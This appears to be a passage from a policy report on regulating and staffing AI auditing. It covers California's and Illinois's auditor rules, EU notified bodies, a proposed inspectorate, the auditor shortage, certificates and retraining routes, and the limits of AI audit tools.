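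The legislature weakened one safeguard. Earlier drafts barred an auditor from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids the people on an audit from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on it. An auditor who hopes to work for the auditee can therefore legally apply as soon as the audit is over, which gives her a reason to be lenient during it.

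Each report must describe the audit's scope and results, suggest measures to address each fault where appropriate, and state whether the auditee followed its own safety standards. It must also list what the team didn't assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access it got. A report on the hiring tool would have to disclose, for example, that the vendor refused to hand over applications from December. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for ten years, long enough for a court or another firm to examine them. A firm that audits the same developer in both states may find it hard to meet this retention requirement while obeying the limits on copying that Illinois allows.

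The auditor must give the report to the auditee, but California doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, so outsiders will mostly learn of a bad audit through complaints. The agency must let people report misconduct online, and auditors may not punish employees who do. The agency can investigate, refer the case to the attorney general, and remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem.

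Licensed accountants must still register, but they satisfy the rules on independence, competence and report contents if they follow their profession's standards and the report covers the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant broke the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates.

A fair argument for this exemption is that accountants already have detailed independence rules and a board that can take away their licences, and a second set of rules could conflict with the first. But those rules don't cover how to spot leaked test data, and the accountancy board will need technical advisers to judge a complaint about it. The agency should at least publish how many such complaints it passes on and what happens to them.

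### Organisations the state designates

A companion law, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a more selective category of auditor, the independent verification organization (IVO). The state can designate an auditor as an IVO if the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to measure them. The agency must publish the application requirements and criteria by January 2028.

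An applicant must show its qualifications and the tests it proposes to use. It may charge the companies it assesses market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency will write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO reports yearly on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

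The bill does not require anyone to hire an auditor. Earlier drafts gave developers a strong incentive to hire one, but that incentive has since changed. Suppose a patient on beta blockers sues the maker of the triage tool after waiting too long in the emergency department.

Under one early version, the maker could have defended itself by proving that the tool was certified when she was injured. A later version would have presumed that the maker took reasonable care unless her lawyer proved otherwise. The final law makes an audit under a recognised standard only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The court can consider it with the other evidence, including the fact that the tool never received a list of medicines.

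A shield would have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient certificate, because it would have protected them as well as a strict one. The final version is safer for the patient, but it gives developers little reason to choose an IVO over a cheaper firm unless insurers or large customers start to insist on one. Supporters of the shield could argue that few developers will pay for a demanding assessment without some reward.

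The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards and write the criteria, and these must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. It should consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate", but the law does not guarantee them a place in the working groups. Developers will therefore help decide what their future assessors must know, and a patient or a rejected nurse may have no say.

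Virginia's HB 797 also concerns independent verification organisations. If several states designate their own, they will have to decide whether to recognise one another's.

### Notified bodies and the European delay

The EU has for decades used designated inspectors, called notified bodies, to check products such as lifts and pacemakers. To become one under the AI Act, an organisation applies to an authority in its own country, usually with a certificate from the national accreditation body. The authority checks its competence, independence and security, then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object. A notified body must not have helped to design or sell the systems it assesses, and must not advise on them as a consultant. It also needs liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability.

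These entry checks are stricter than the checks for California's register, but they apply to few AI systems. The vendor of a hiring tool can assess its own product and put the EU's CE mark on it. Biometric systems, such as some kinds of face recognition, are the main exception in the Act's own list of high-risk uses, but even their providers can choose to check themselves if they have fully applied the official European standards. A triage tool may need a notified body because the EU's rules on medical devices require one for most software that informs treatment.

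A hospital manager can tell the two cases apart by the CE mark. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the letters. If there is no number, the vendor assessed its own product.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The delay gives notified bodies more time to hire and train staff. It may also discourage organisations from applying to become notified bodies, since they would be paying specialists for a year or more before the work arrived. If the overdue European standards for biometric systems still aren't ready in December 2027, providers won't be able to rely on them to assess their own systems and will need a notified body, perhaps all in the same few months.

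### What each kind of approval checks

An audit firm may advertise itself as registered, licensed, accredited or designated, and these words describe quite different checks.

| Approval | What somebody checks | What the check can miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Whether the auditor has filed its details and procedures and paid the fee | Whether the procedures are any good | California's AB 1405 |
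| Licensing | Whether a person has the required education and has passed an exam | Skills the exam leaves out | Certified public accountants |
| Accreditation | Whether a firm's staff and procedures meet a standard, often by watching an audit | What the firm does when nobody is watching | Certifiers approved under ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Designation | Whether a firm meets a government's criteria for a particular job | Anything the criteria leave out | Notified bodies in the EU, IVOs in California |

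The firm that offered to audit the hiring tool for $25,000, and had never failed a product, could get and keep all four kinds of approval while reporting a misleading ratio. It could register by filing a respectable procedure, and its staff might hold accounting licences. An accreditation body could watch one of its audits, for which the firm would presumably send its best people. A state agency might read and approve its proposed methods. The firm could then leave the late applications out of the count and report a ratio of 0.81 instead of 0.75.

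The approvals still help keep out incompetent auditors. An exam on AI auditing would probably have excluded whoever used random scores in New York, and accreditation should expose a firm with no procedure for choosing samples. The approvals are less effective at restraining lenient auditors. To catch leniency, someone has to repeat part of a finished audit.

### An inspectorate for AI auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron, inspects the finished work of company auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for frontier AI. It would select finished audits without warning and rerun their most important tests. California's agency can investigate after a complaint, but the law doesn't require it to carry out routine inspections. The Illinois agency can charge large developers fees to cover its costs, which could help pay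 for inspections if lawmakers gave it that job.

Such a body would have to be strict to deter lenient audits. Suppose a lenient report protects $100,000 of an audit firm's future fees. Inspectors repeat one audit in five, and they detect leniency in four out of five of the lenient audits they repeat. The firm then has a 16 per cent chance of being caught, so the penalty must be above $625,000 for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. A fine of that size could bankrupt a small firm. A two-year ban from auditing might also deter leniency, and would be easier to impose on a firm that couldn't pay a fine.

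In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor had gathered too little evidence in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors choose many audits because the audits look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. The findings suggest that inspectors find faults nobody else would have reported, but that two decades of inspections haven't stopped firms from making them.

Large firms can also undermine inspections by finding out in advance which audits will be checked. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB employees the firm had hired. Partners used the lists to tidy up their files before the inspectors came, and in 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty. The risk would be greater for an AI inspectorate, because it would recruit from the same small group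 of experts as the developers and the audit firms. It should keep secret which audits it will inspect until the day of the visit, and make departing staff wait before joining a firm they inspected.

Capture can happen less visibly through the cost of compliance. A large accounting firm can employ a department to handle inspections, but a four-person specialist firm that knows far more about language models may give up. Desai makes a similar point about small developers, who could find assurance too expensive. Inspection fees that rise with a firm's audit income would help, as would shorter inspections for firms that do only a few narrow audits.

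Another reasonable objection is that the rules are fragmented. An audit firm could soon face one set of rules in Illinois, another in California, European rules for some products, and those of the standards authority that developers are planning. Skadden calls the state laws a patchwork and notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed them, so a future federal law might override some of them. California has tried to limit the duplication. Under CalMatters' text of SB 813, the agency must follow existing audit standards where practicable and accept reports that companies prepared for substantially similar requirements. States could go further and share a single inspectorate. Accounting offers a partial precedent, since American accountants hold licences from individual states but all sit the same national exam.

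Some assessments of frontier models may be simpler without private auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal rules, observes that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing. If a state has to train inspectors to rerun tests on five companies' models, those inspectors could run the original tests.

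According to the same critique, however, OpenAI's proposal would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate each model before release, but let the developer go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. An agency too short-staffed to meet its deadlines could not stop a release. Governments can also change what their testers look for, as the White House did when it told NIST to drop misinformation and diversity from its framework. Even if public institutes test for weapons and cyberattacks, somebody still has to inspect the private auditors who check a developer's other claims. Hiring tools have far too many vendors for the government to test them all, so an inspectorate that samples finished audits suits them well.

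The last worry is that registration may reassure buyers more than it should. California requires auditors to display their registration number clearly on all advertisements for covered audits, but the notice that registration is not an endorsement goes on the agency's website. A hospital manager who sees "California Registered AI Auditor No. 214" in a brochure will probably assume that the state has examined the firm. The agency could use its rulemaking power to require the notice next to the number.

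An inspectorate could create the same impression on a larger scale if readers assumed that every inspected firm was good. The PCAOB publishes its inspection reports without naming the companies whose audits it criticises, and keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. An investor can therefore learn that a firm did poor work, but not whether this included its audit of the accounts she relied on. An inspectorate for AI auditors should name the product and version in each audit it faults, so that a hospital using that version can retest it.

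## The shortage of auditors, and training engineers to become them

Lawmakers in Illinois and California wrote rules for AI auditors without knowing how many people could do the work, and there is still no reliable count. The available figures cover related jobs, whole industries or a single organisation, and one much-needed piece of evidence comes from an association that sells training.

### What the head counts measure

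*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) was the first broad attempt to count AI auditors. Its researchers catalogued 438 people at 189 organisations who audited AI or did closely related work. They held ten interviews with leaders in the field, then surveyed contacts at all 189 organisations and got 152 replies. Only 56 respondents had ever taken part in an audit, and only 11 of those considered themselves third-party auditors. The rest of the sample was mostly researchers and advocates, with three regulators. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told the researchers that AI auditing was "sort of an aspirational category".

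The respondents may not have been typical, and a catalogue like this can miss auditors who work inside companies and publish nothing. It is still a useful baseline because it dates from before New York's law took effect.

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy, concluded that the supply of capable evaluators was lagging behind AI. The strongest wording in NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), about a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts and the people ready to do the work, is quoted from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The gap may well be real, but the IAPP has a reason to emphasise it because it sells a certificate in AI governance.

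Wiese, Rathinam and colleagues analysed more than four million advertisements for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023, and found that employers were seeking over 100,000 people a year with skills in AI ethics or governance. Most of these jobs were presumably inside companies that build or use AI, so the figure is better evidence of competition for potential auditors than of demand for audits.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that Britain's AI assurance market has more than 524 companies, about 161 of them based in the UK, with some 12,500 employees. These figures cover many kinds of assurance work, and the government says that firms offering independent assessments are a relatively small part of the market.

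Very few people audit frontier AI. METR, the non-profit that studied Anthropic from the inside, had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider article. It was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 and still couldn't fill its posts. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said it could raise the money to grow several times over but couldn't find the people.

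The European Commission publishes a list of notified bodies, but it doesn't show how many specialists each one employs or when they are available. When the EU's stricter rules for medical devices took effect in May 2021, national authorities had approved only about 20 notified bodies to apply them. Two years later the EU extended manufacturers' deadlines, partly because the notified bodies couldn't keep up with the work. The maker of a triage tool may need the same organisations to check its AI as well.

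### Dozens of specialists and thousands of generalists

The shortage differs between frontier models and everyday systems. Irwin reports that a bill before the Massachusetts legislature in November 2026 would require a compliance audit of each large developer every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. If the bill covered five developers and each evaluation examined four risks, the evaluations would require 60 risk studies a year. If each study and each of the five compliance audits took as much work as METR's study of Anthropic's research speed-up, about 27.5 person-weeks, the total would be nearly 1,800 person-weeks a year, or 40 people working full time.

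A profession of forty people would be small, but still larger than METR's entire staff. Some of the forty would need to know how to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Nat Purser of the non-profit AVERI told Irwin that ongoing auditing is "a really intensive ask", though she doesn't think the problem is insurmountable.

If a country required an audit like the triage tool's, at about 70 working days each, for 3,000 everyday systems a year, it would need about 1,000 full-time auditors. Most of them would need an uncommon combination of fairly common skills, so courses could do a lot to train them. Courses would help much less with auditing frontier systems, because the people with the rarest knowledge already work for the developers. Higher pay, secondments and government institutes are more likely to help there.

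### Why so few people do the work

Pay is the obvious cause of the shortage. AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that AI companies have so much talent because investors' money lets them pay much higher salaries, and that correcting the imbalance would take governments a long time (transcript on openparliament.ca). NTIA noted that talent is concentrated inside private laboratories, citing a comment by one of them, Anthropic.

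Salary can't be the whole explanation, though, because METR says its base salaries are competitive with those of the top laboratories. Developers can also offer employees shares that may multiply in value. A non-profit has no shares to give, and an evaluator who held the developer's shares would no longer be independent. There are also few people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, whatever the pay.

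Uncertain demand has also discouraged training. New York's RAISE Act originally required outside audits, but the version the governor signed did not. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. A firm that had hired ten trainees at $90,000 a year to be ready for the original date would have spent $1.2 million on their salaries during the delay. Demand is now rising abruptly. Six AI companies have promised to appoint auditors by the end of December 2026, and Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

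Customers could create steadier demand for audits without a law. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), a discussion paper on how AI assurance might become a profession, considers market pressure as well as regulation, and appeared as governments were turning towards deregulation. According to Computer Weekly, the institute warns that market incentives can replace formal rules only if organisations first agree on definitions and practices. Otherwise, a customer who asks for "an audit" may get the cheapest service sold under that name, and auditors who do better work may go unrewarded.

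Trainees also get too little practice. A junior auditor may see only three systems in a year, while a junior doctor sees hundreds of patients, and may have to keep all three confidential. NTIA warns that non-disclosure agreements limit what red-teamers, outsiders who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can tell others. British assurance firms complain that clients often withhold necessary information. Many people are willing to look for faults when they are given access, as thousands did in an exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023.

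Finally, teachers don't agree on what to teach. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) point out in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that an audit might examine the data, the model, the developer's managers or the way it tests its products, and that nobody has settled what standard any of these must meet to pass. Trainees can also learn bad methods from reputable sources. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum review's finding that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could do harm.

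Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied auditors' skills for the UK government. They found that firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use for auditors. A large accounting firm can afford this, but a firm of four people may spend a year training an engineer and then lose her to a developer that pays twice as much.

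### Three routes into the work

The Turing researchers concluded that there was no clear and accessible route into AI auditing. In practice, people enter the field by three routes. The times in the table are rough estimates for part-time study.

| Starting point | What the person has to learn | Time before useful on a team | Likely early mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software or machine-learning engineer | Evidence, sampling, interviewing, independence and the law of one field | 6–12 months | Testing only what the vendor supplies |
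| Accountant or IT auditor | Statistics, how models learn, and how test results can mislead | 9–18 months | Accepting a tidy record of a bad test |
| Nurse, recruiter or other expert in the field of use | Enough audit method and machine learning to question both | A few weeks, in a supporting role | Assuming that every workplace is like their own |

The hardest thing for an engineer to learn may be not to fix the problems she finds in an audit. If a triage tool treats a missing temperature as normal, her instinct is to write the repair and send it to the vendor, but then she will be checking her own work at the next audit. She also has to distrust logs, which engineers are used to trusting. The law is less of an obstacle than it looks, because she only needs to recognise a legal question, such as whether an employer may use different cut-off scores for men and women, and take it to a lawyer.

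Accountants have the habits that engineers lack, but may not see that an impressive accuracy figure came from leaked test data. They should build a small model, leak the test answers into its training data, and watch its score rise, because reading about leakage won't be enough. The Turing researchers found that governance audits require more leadership and strategy, while technical assessments require deeper knowledge of AI. Accountants can therefore start sooner on governance audits, and engineers on technical ones.

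Experts in the field where an algorithm is used, such as emergency doctors, are the quickest to bring into an audit team because the team needs them for what they already know. Those who want to lead audits have to learn both of the other trades, which could take two years or more.

Nobody has compared how auditors from the three routes perform on the same system. But specific training seemed to matter more than degrees in the factory study, which is a reason to focus more on what trainees practise than on their background.

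### What the certificates test

A person who wants a credential can choose among several.

| Certificate | Who can take it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit | People who already hold an audit or accounting qualification that ISACA recognises | 90 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours. Nearly half concern how organisations build and run AI, and the rest cover governance, risk and audit techniques. |
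| IAPP's AI Governance Professional | Anyone | 100 multiple-choice questions in just under three hours on AI governance, the relevant laws, and the development and use of AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor, from various training companies | Usually anyone, though experience helps | Typically a five-day course with an exam on the standard and on how to run an audit |
| ForHumanity's auditor certificates | People who study a particular audit scheme | Knowledge of that scheme's criteria, for example on disability and accessibility |
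| International Association of Algorithmic Auditors' certificate | People who take its programme | A course that includes training in AI audits |

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, requires an earlier qualification for its certificate, so the certificate is the best suited to people who already know how to audit and of little immediate use to an engineer who doesn't. The IAPP's certificate suits someone who will run an AI policy inside a company. In an article on AI assurance skills by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, one practitioner says companies are widely adopting ISO/IEC 42001, and that people like her can now get certified as auditors against it. That certification qualifies a person to audit a vendor's management system, but it doesn't qualify them to audit the vendor's hiring tool.

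Multiple-choice exams are cheap to mark, and their results are hard to dispute. They can test whether a candidate knows what data leakage is, but not whether she would notice it in a hospital dataset with 40 columns.

Faveri and colleagues worry that competition between certificates will drive standards down. Issuers compete for candidates, many of whom will prefer a certificate that costs less and takes less time. An employer who can't tell a demanding exam from an easy one will pay people who passed either the same. Faveri and colleagues made this prediction in 2024, without pass rates or other data to show that standards had fallen. But a year later the UK government found that the quality of existing certificates was hard to judge, and that none were issued by an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

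They want governments to set a minimum level of training and credentialing. ForHumanity, a charity that offers audit services, also wants certified auditors to be liable for "false assurance of compliance". Liability would give auditors a good reason to be careful, although insurance could cost a small firm more than it earns from its first few audits. NTIA warns that strict credentials could shrink the already small supply of auditors. It suggests that openness about an audit's methods and aims may be the most important check on quality, which seems right for the next few years.

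Issuers could make certificates more informative by adding a practical exam in which candidates look for planted faults, and publishing the results. Employers could then compare courses, seeing for example that the typical graduate of one found six faults in ten and the typical graduate of another found three.

### Britain's attempt to build a profession

The UK government's September 2025 roadmap is one of the more developed public plans. It compared three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual auditors, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with individuals. Certifying a process could imply a consensus on methods that doesn't exist, and it can be slow. The roadmap notes that certification under an older scheme for the security of computer products took six months to a year on average, and that many firms stayed out because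 of the cost.

The government promised to convene a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of skills and competencies, and to work out what information auditors need from clients. Certification or registration would come later, possibly starting with auditors. The government also promised an £11 million innovation fund, opening to applicants in spring 2026.

Progress has been slower than needed. The government announced the consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, leads the consortium, whose members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The skills framework, the code and a process for registering people who follow it are due in the consortium's first year, which presumably runs to mid-2027. The trade association techUK, which leads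 a group of industry advisers, admits in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that people in the field are "largely piecing it together themselves".

At the end of September the code and the framework were still under way, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a conference on the roadmap's anniversary. Speakers were to discuss what the innovation fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", so the fund was well behind schedule, although the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) had listed it as active in July. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement, which should help different auditors get comparable results.

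Some members of the consortium have a commercial interest in its work. BCS offers professional qualifications in computing, and the British Standards Institution sells algorithm testing. They know more about running exams than a ministry does, so excluding them would be foolish. But the consortium could publish the framework for anyone to teach, and ask a body that sells no courses to approve the exams.

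A larger weakness is that the £11 million will pay for new methods and tools, while the government has postponed deciding whether to invest in training. If a year of part-time study and supervised practice cost £20,000 a person, the same sum would train 550 people. Better tools may be worth more in the long run, but they still require people who know how to use them.

British regulators are also trying to share the skills they have. In April 2026 their joint forum on digital regulation, the DRCF (2026), relaunched a group where staff who audit regulated companies' AI can compare methods and hear from outside experts. This is cheap and sensible, but it trains few new auditors. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. Two members of Congress,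 Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, told Irwin they were writing a bill under which the government would do some of the assessments while private capacity grew. That would avoid the common mistake of setting a start date for compulsory audits without ensuring there will be enough auditors.

Existing programmes that retrain engineers aim to prepare them for research jobs. ARENA, a course in London, spends around five weeks teaching about 30 people at a time to work on the safety of language models, including how to build evaluations. It doesn't set out to teach audit evidence or employment law. An audit course of similar length could use the same intensive format. Its organisers should publish how many faults students found before and after the course, since the number who got jobs partly reflects how badly employers needed staff.

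### A year's retraining for one engineer

For example, a software engineer who has spent eight years building appointment systems for hospitals may write good code but have never trained a model or interviewed anyone about a mistake. She could study ten hours a week for nine months while keeping her job, then join an audit firm as a trainee for three months.

| Months | What she studies | What she has to produce |
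|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Statistics and machine learning | A small triage model, with a measurement of how much leaked data inflates its accuracy |
| 4–5 | Sampling, evidence and independence | A check of the arithmetic in ten published New York bias audits |
| 6 | Health law and the main AI standards | A criterion, drawn from a vague contract clause, that two strangers apply in the same way |
| 7 | Interviewing | Recorded interviews with a nurse and a receptionist, which a social researcher marks |
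| 8–9 | How to run and write up an audit, including a five-day lead auditor course | A ten-page report on a deliberately faulty system |
| 10–12 | Supervised work on two real audits | Test results that an experienced auditor repeats |

The New York audits are excellent practice material because they are free and short, and many contain mistakes. Trainees are likely to remember the mistakes they find themselves.

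Teachers should test an engineer before and after an auditing course by giving her a system with ten planted faults, using different faults each time. If she finds three faults in the first test and eight in the second, the course has probably worked. If she finds only three again, certifying her won't help her clients.

The engineer's part-time study takes about 390 hours. Her trainee pay of $10,000 a month comes to $30,000 over three months, half the price of the careful hiring-tool audit described earlier. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than supervision. Suppose a country has 50 experienced lead auditors who can each train two people a year, half the trainees stay, and a trainee needs three years before she can lead an audit. The number of lead auditors won't rise for three years, then will double to 100 in the fourth. An engineer who starts in January 2027 could be a useful member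 of a team when the Illinois duty begins a year later, but she won't be ready to sign the report.

### What AI tools can take over

AI tools could reduce the number of auditors needed. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe audit departments that already use AI agents to test controls continuously, on every record instead of a sample. At the hospital, an agent could check the log of every low-ranked application to see whether a recruiter opened it. That would remove the risk that a sample of 60 is unrepresentative, but it wouldn't reveal a recruiter who opens each application and closes it unread.

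The tools are improving fast. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and have reached as much as 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Writing test code, converting records and searching documents for contradictions are all tasks with checkable answers.

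Models did much worse when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The staff may have judged the designs harshly because models that could produce them might replace their own work, but harshness alone would not easily explain why they found none useful. The result applies to the models available in late 2026 and could soon be out of date.

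The triage audit gives a sense of how much time tools might save. The team's estimates total 68 working days, including 25 for the statistician and the engineer. If tools did all of those two people's work perfectly, 43 days would remain, plus perhaps five for checking the tools. The same amount of human work would then cover about 1.4 times as many audits, which would help but fall far short of ending a shortage. The gain could be larger for a frontier model, because more of the work is technical.

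Running many copies of a tool doesn't remove the blind spots they share with the system they check. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for the faults that remain. If γ is the share of faults that the shared model can't detect, and each checker independently misses a share *q* of the others, the chance that a fault escapes all *k* checkers is γ + (1 − γ)*q*ᵏ. If γ is 10 per cent and *q* is 30 per cent, one checker misses 37 per cent of faults and five miss just over 10 per cent, but even a thousand can't get below 10 per cent. A person who finds half of the remaining faults by another method would reduce the share missed to 5 per cent.

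People can share blind spots too. Ghanem and Al-Bander recall an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Auditors who all took the same course and learned the same checklist might also miss the same faults. This is a good reason to keep all three routes into the profession open, even once there is an agreed syllabus.

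Tools could also worsen the shortage of experienced auditors. Trainees have traditionally learned by doing the simple checks, which firms will automate first. The trainee on the triage audit should therefore read 50 patient files herself before she sees the tool's results, even though this is slower.

Some decisions should stay with people for now because models are poor at them, such as which tests to invent for a new kind of system. Others would need a person even if the models were excellent. Somebody has to decide how many urgent patients a hospital's tool may rank too low before it is unacceptable, and patients will reasonably want to know who decided. Somebody also has to sign the report. If a patient on beta blockers is later harmed, her lawyer can ask why the lead auditor accepted the vendor's explanation. The auditor would need a better answer than that the software recommended it,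 because the audit was supposed to stop the hospital from giving that same answer.
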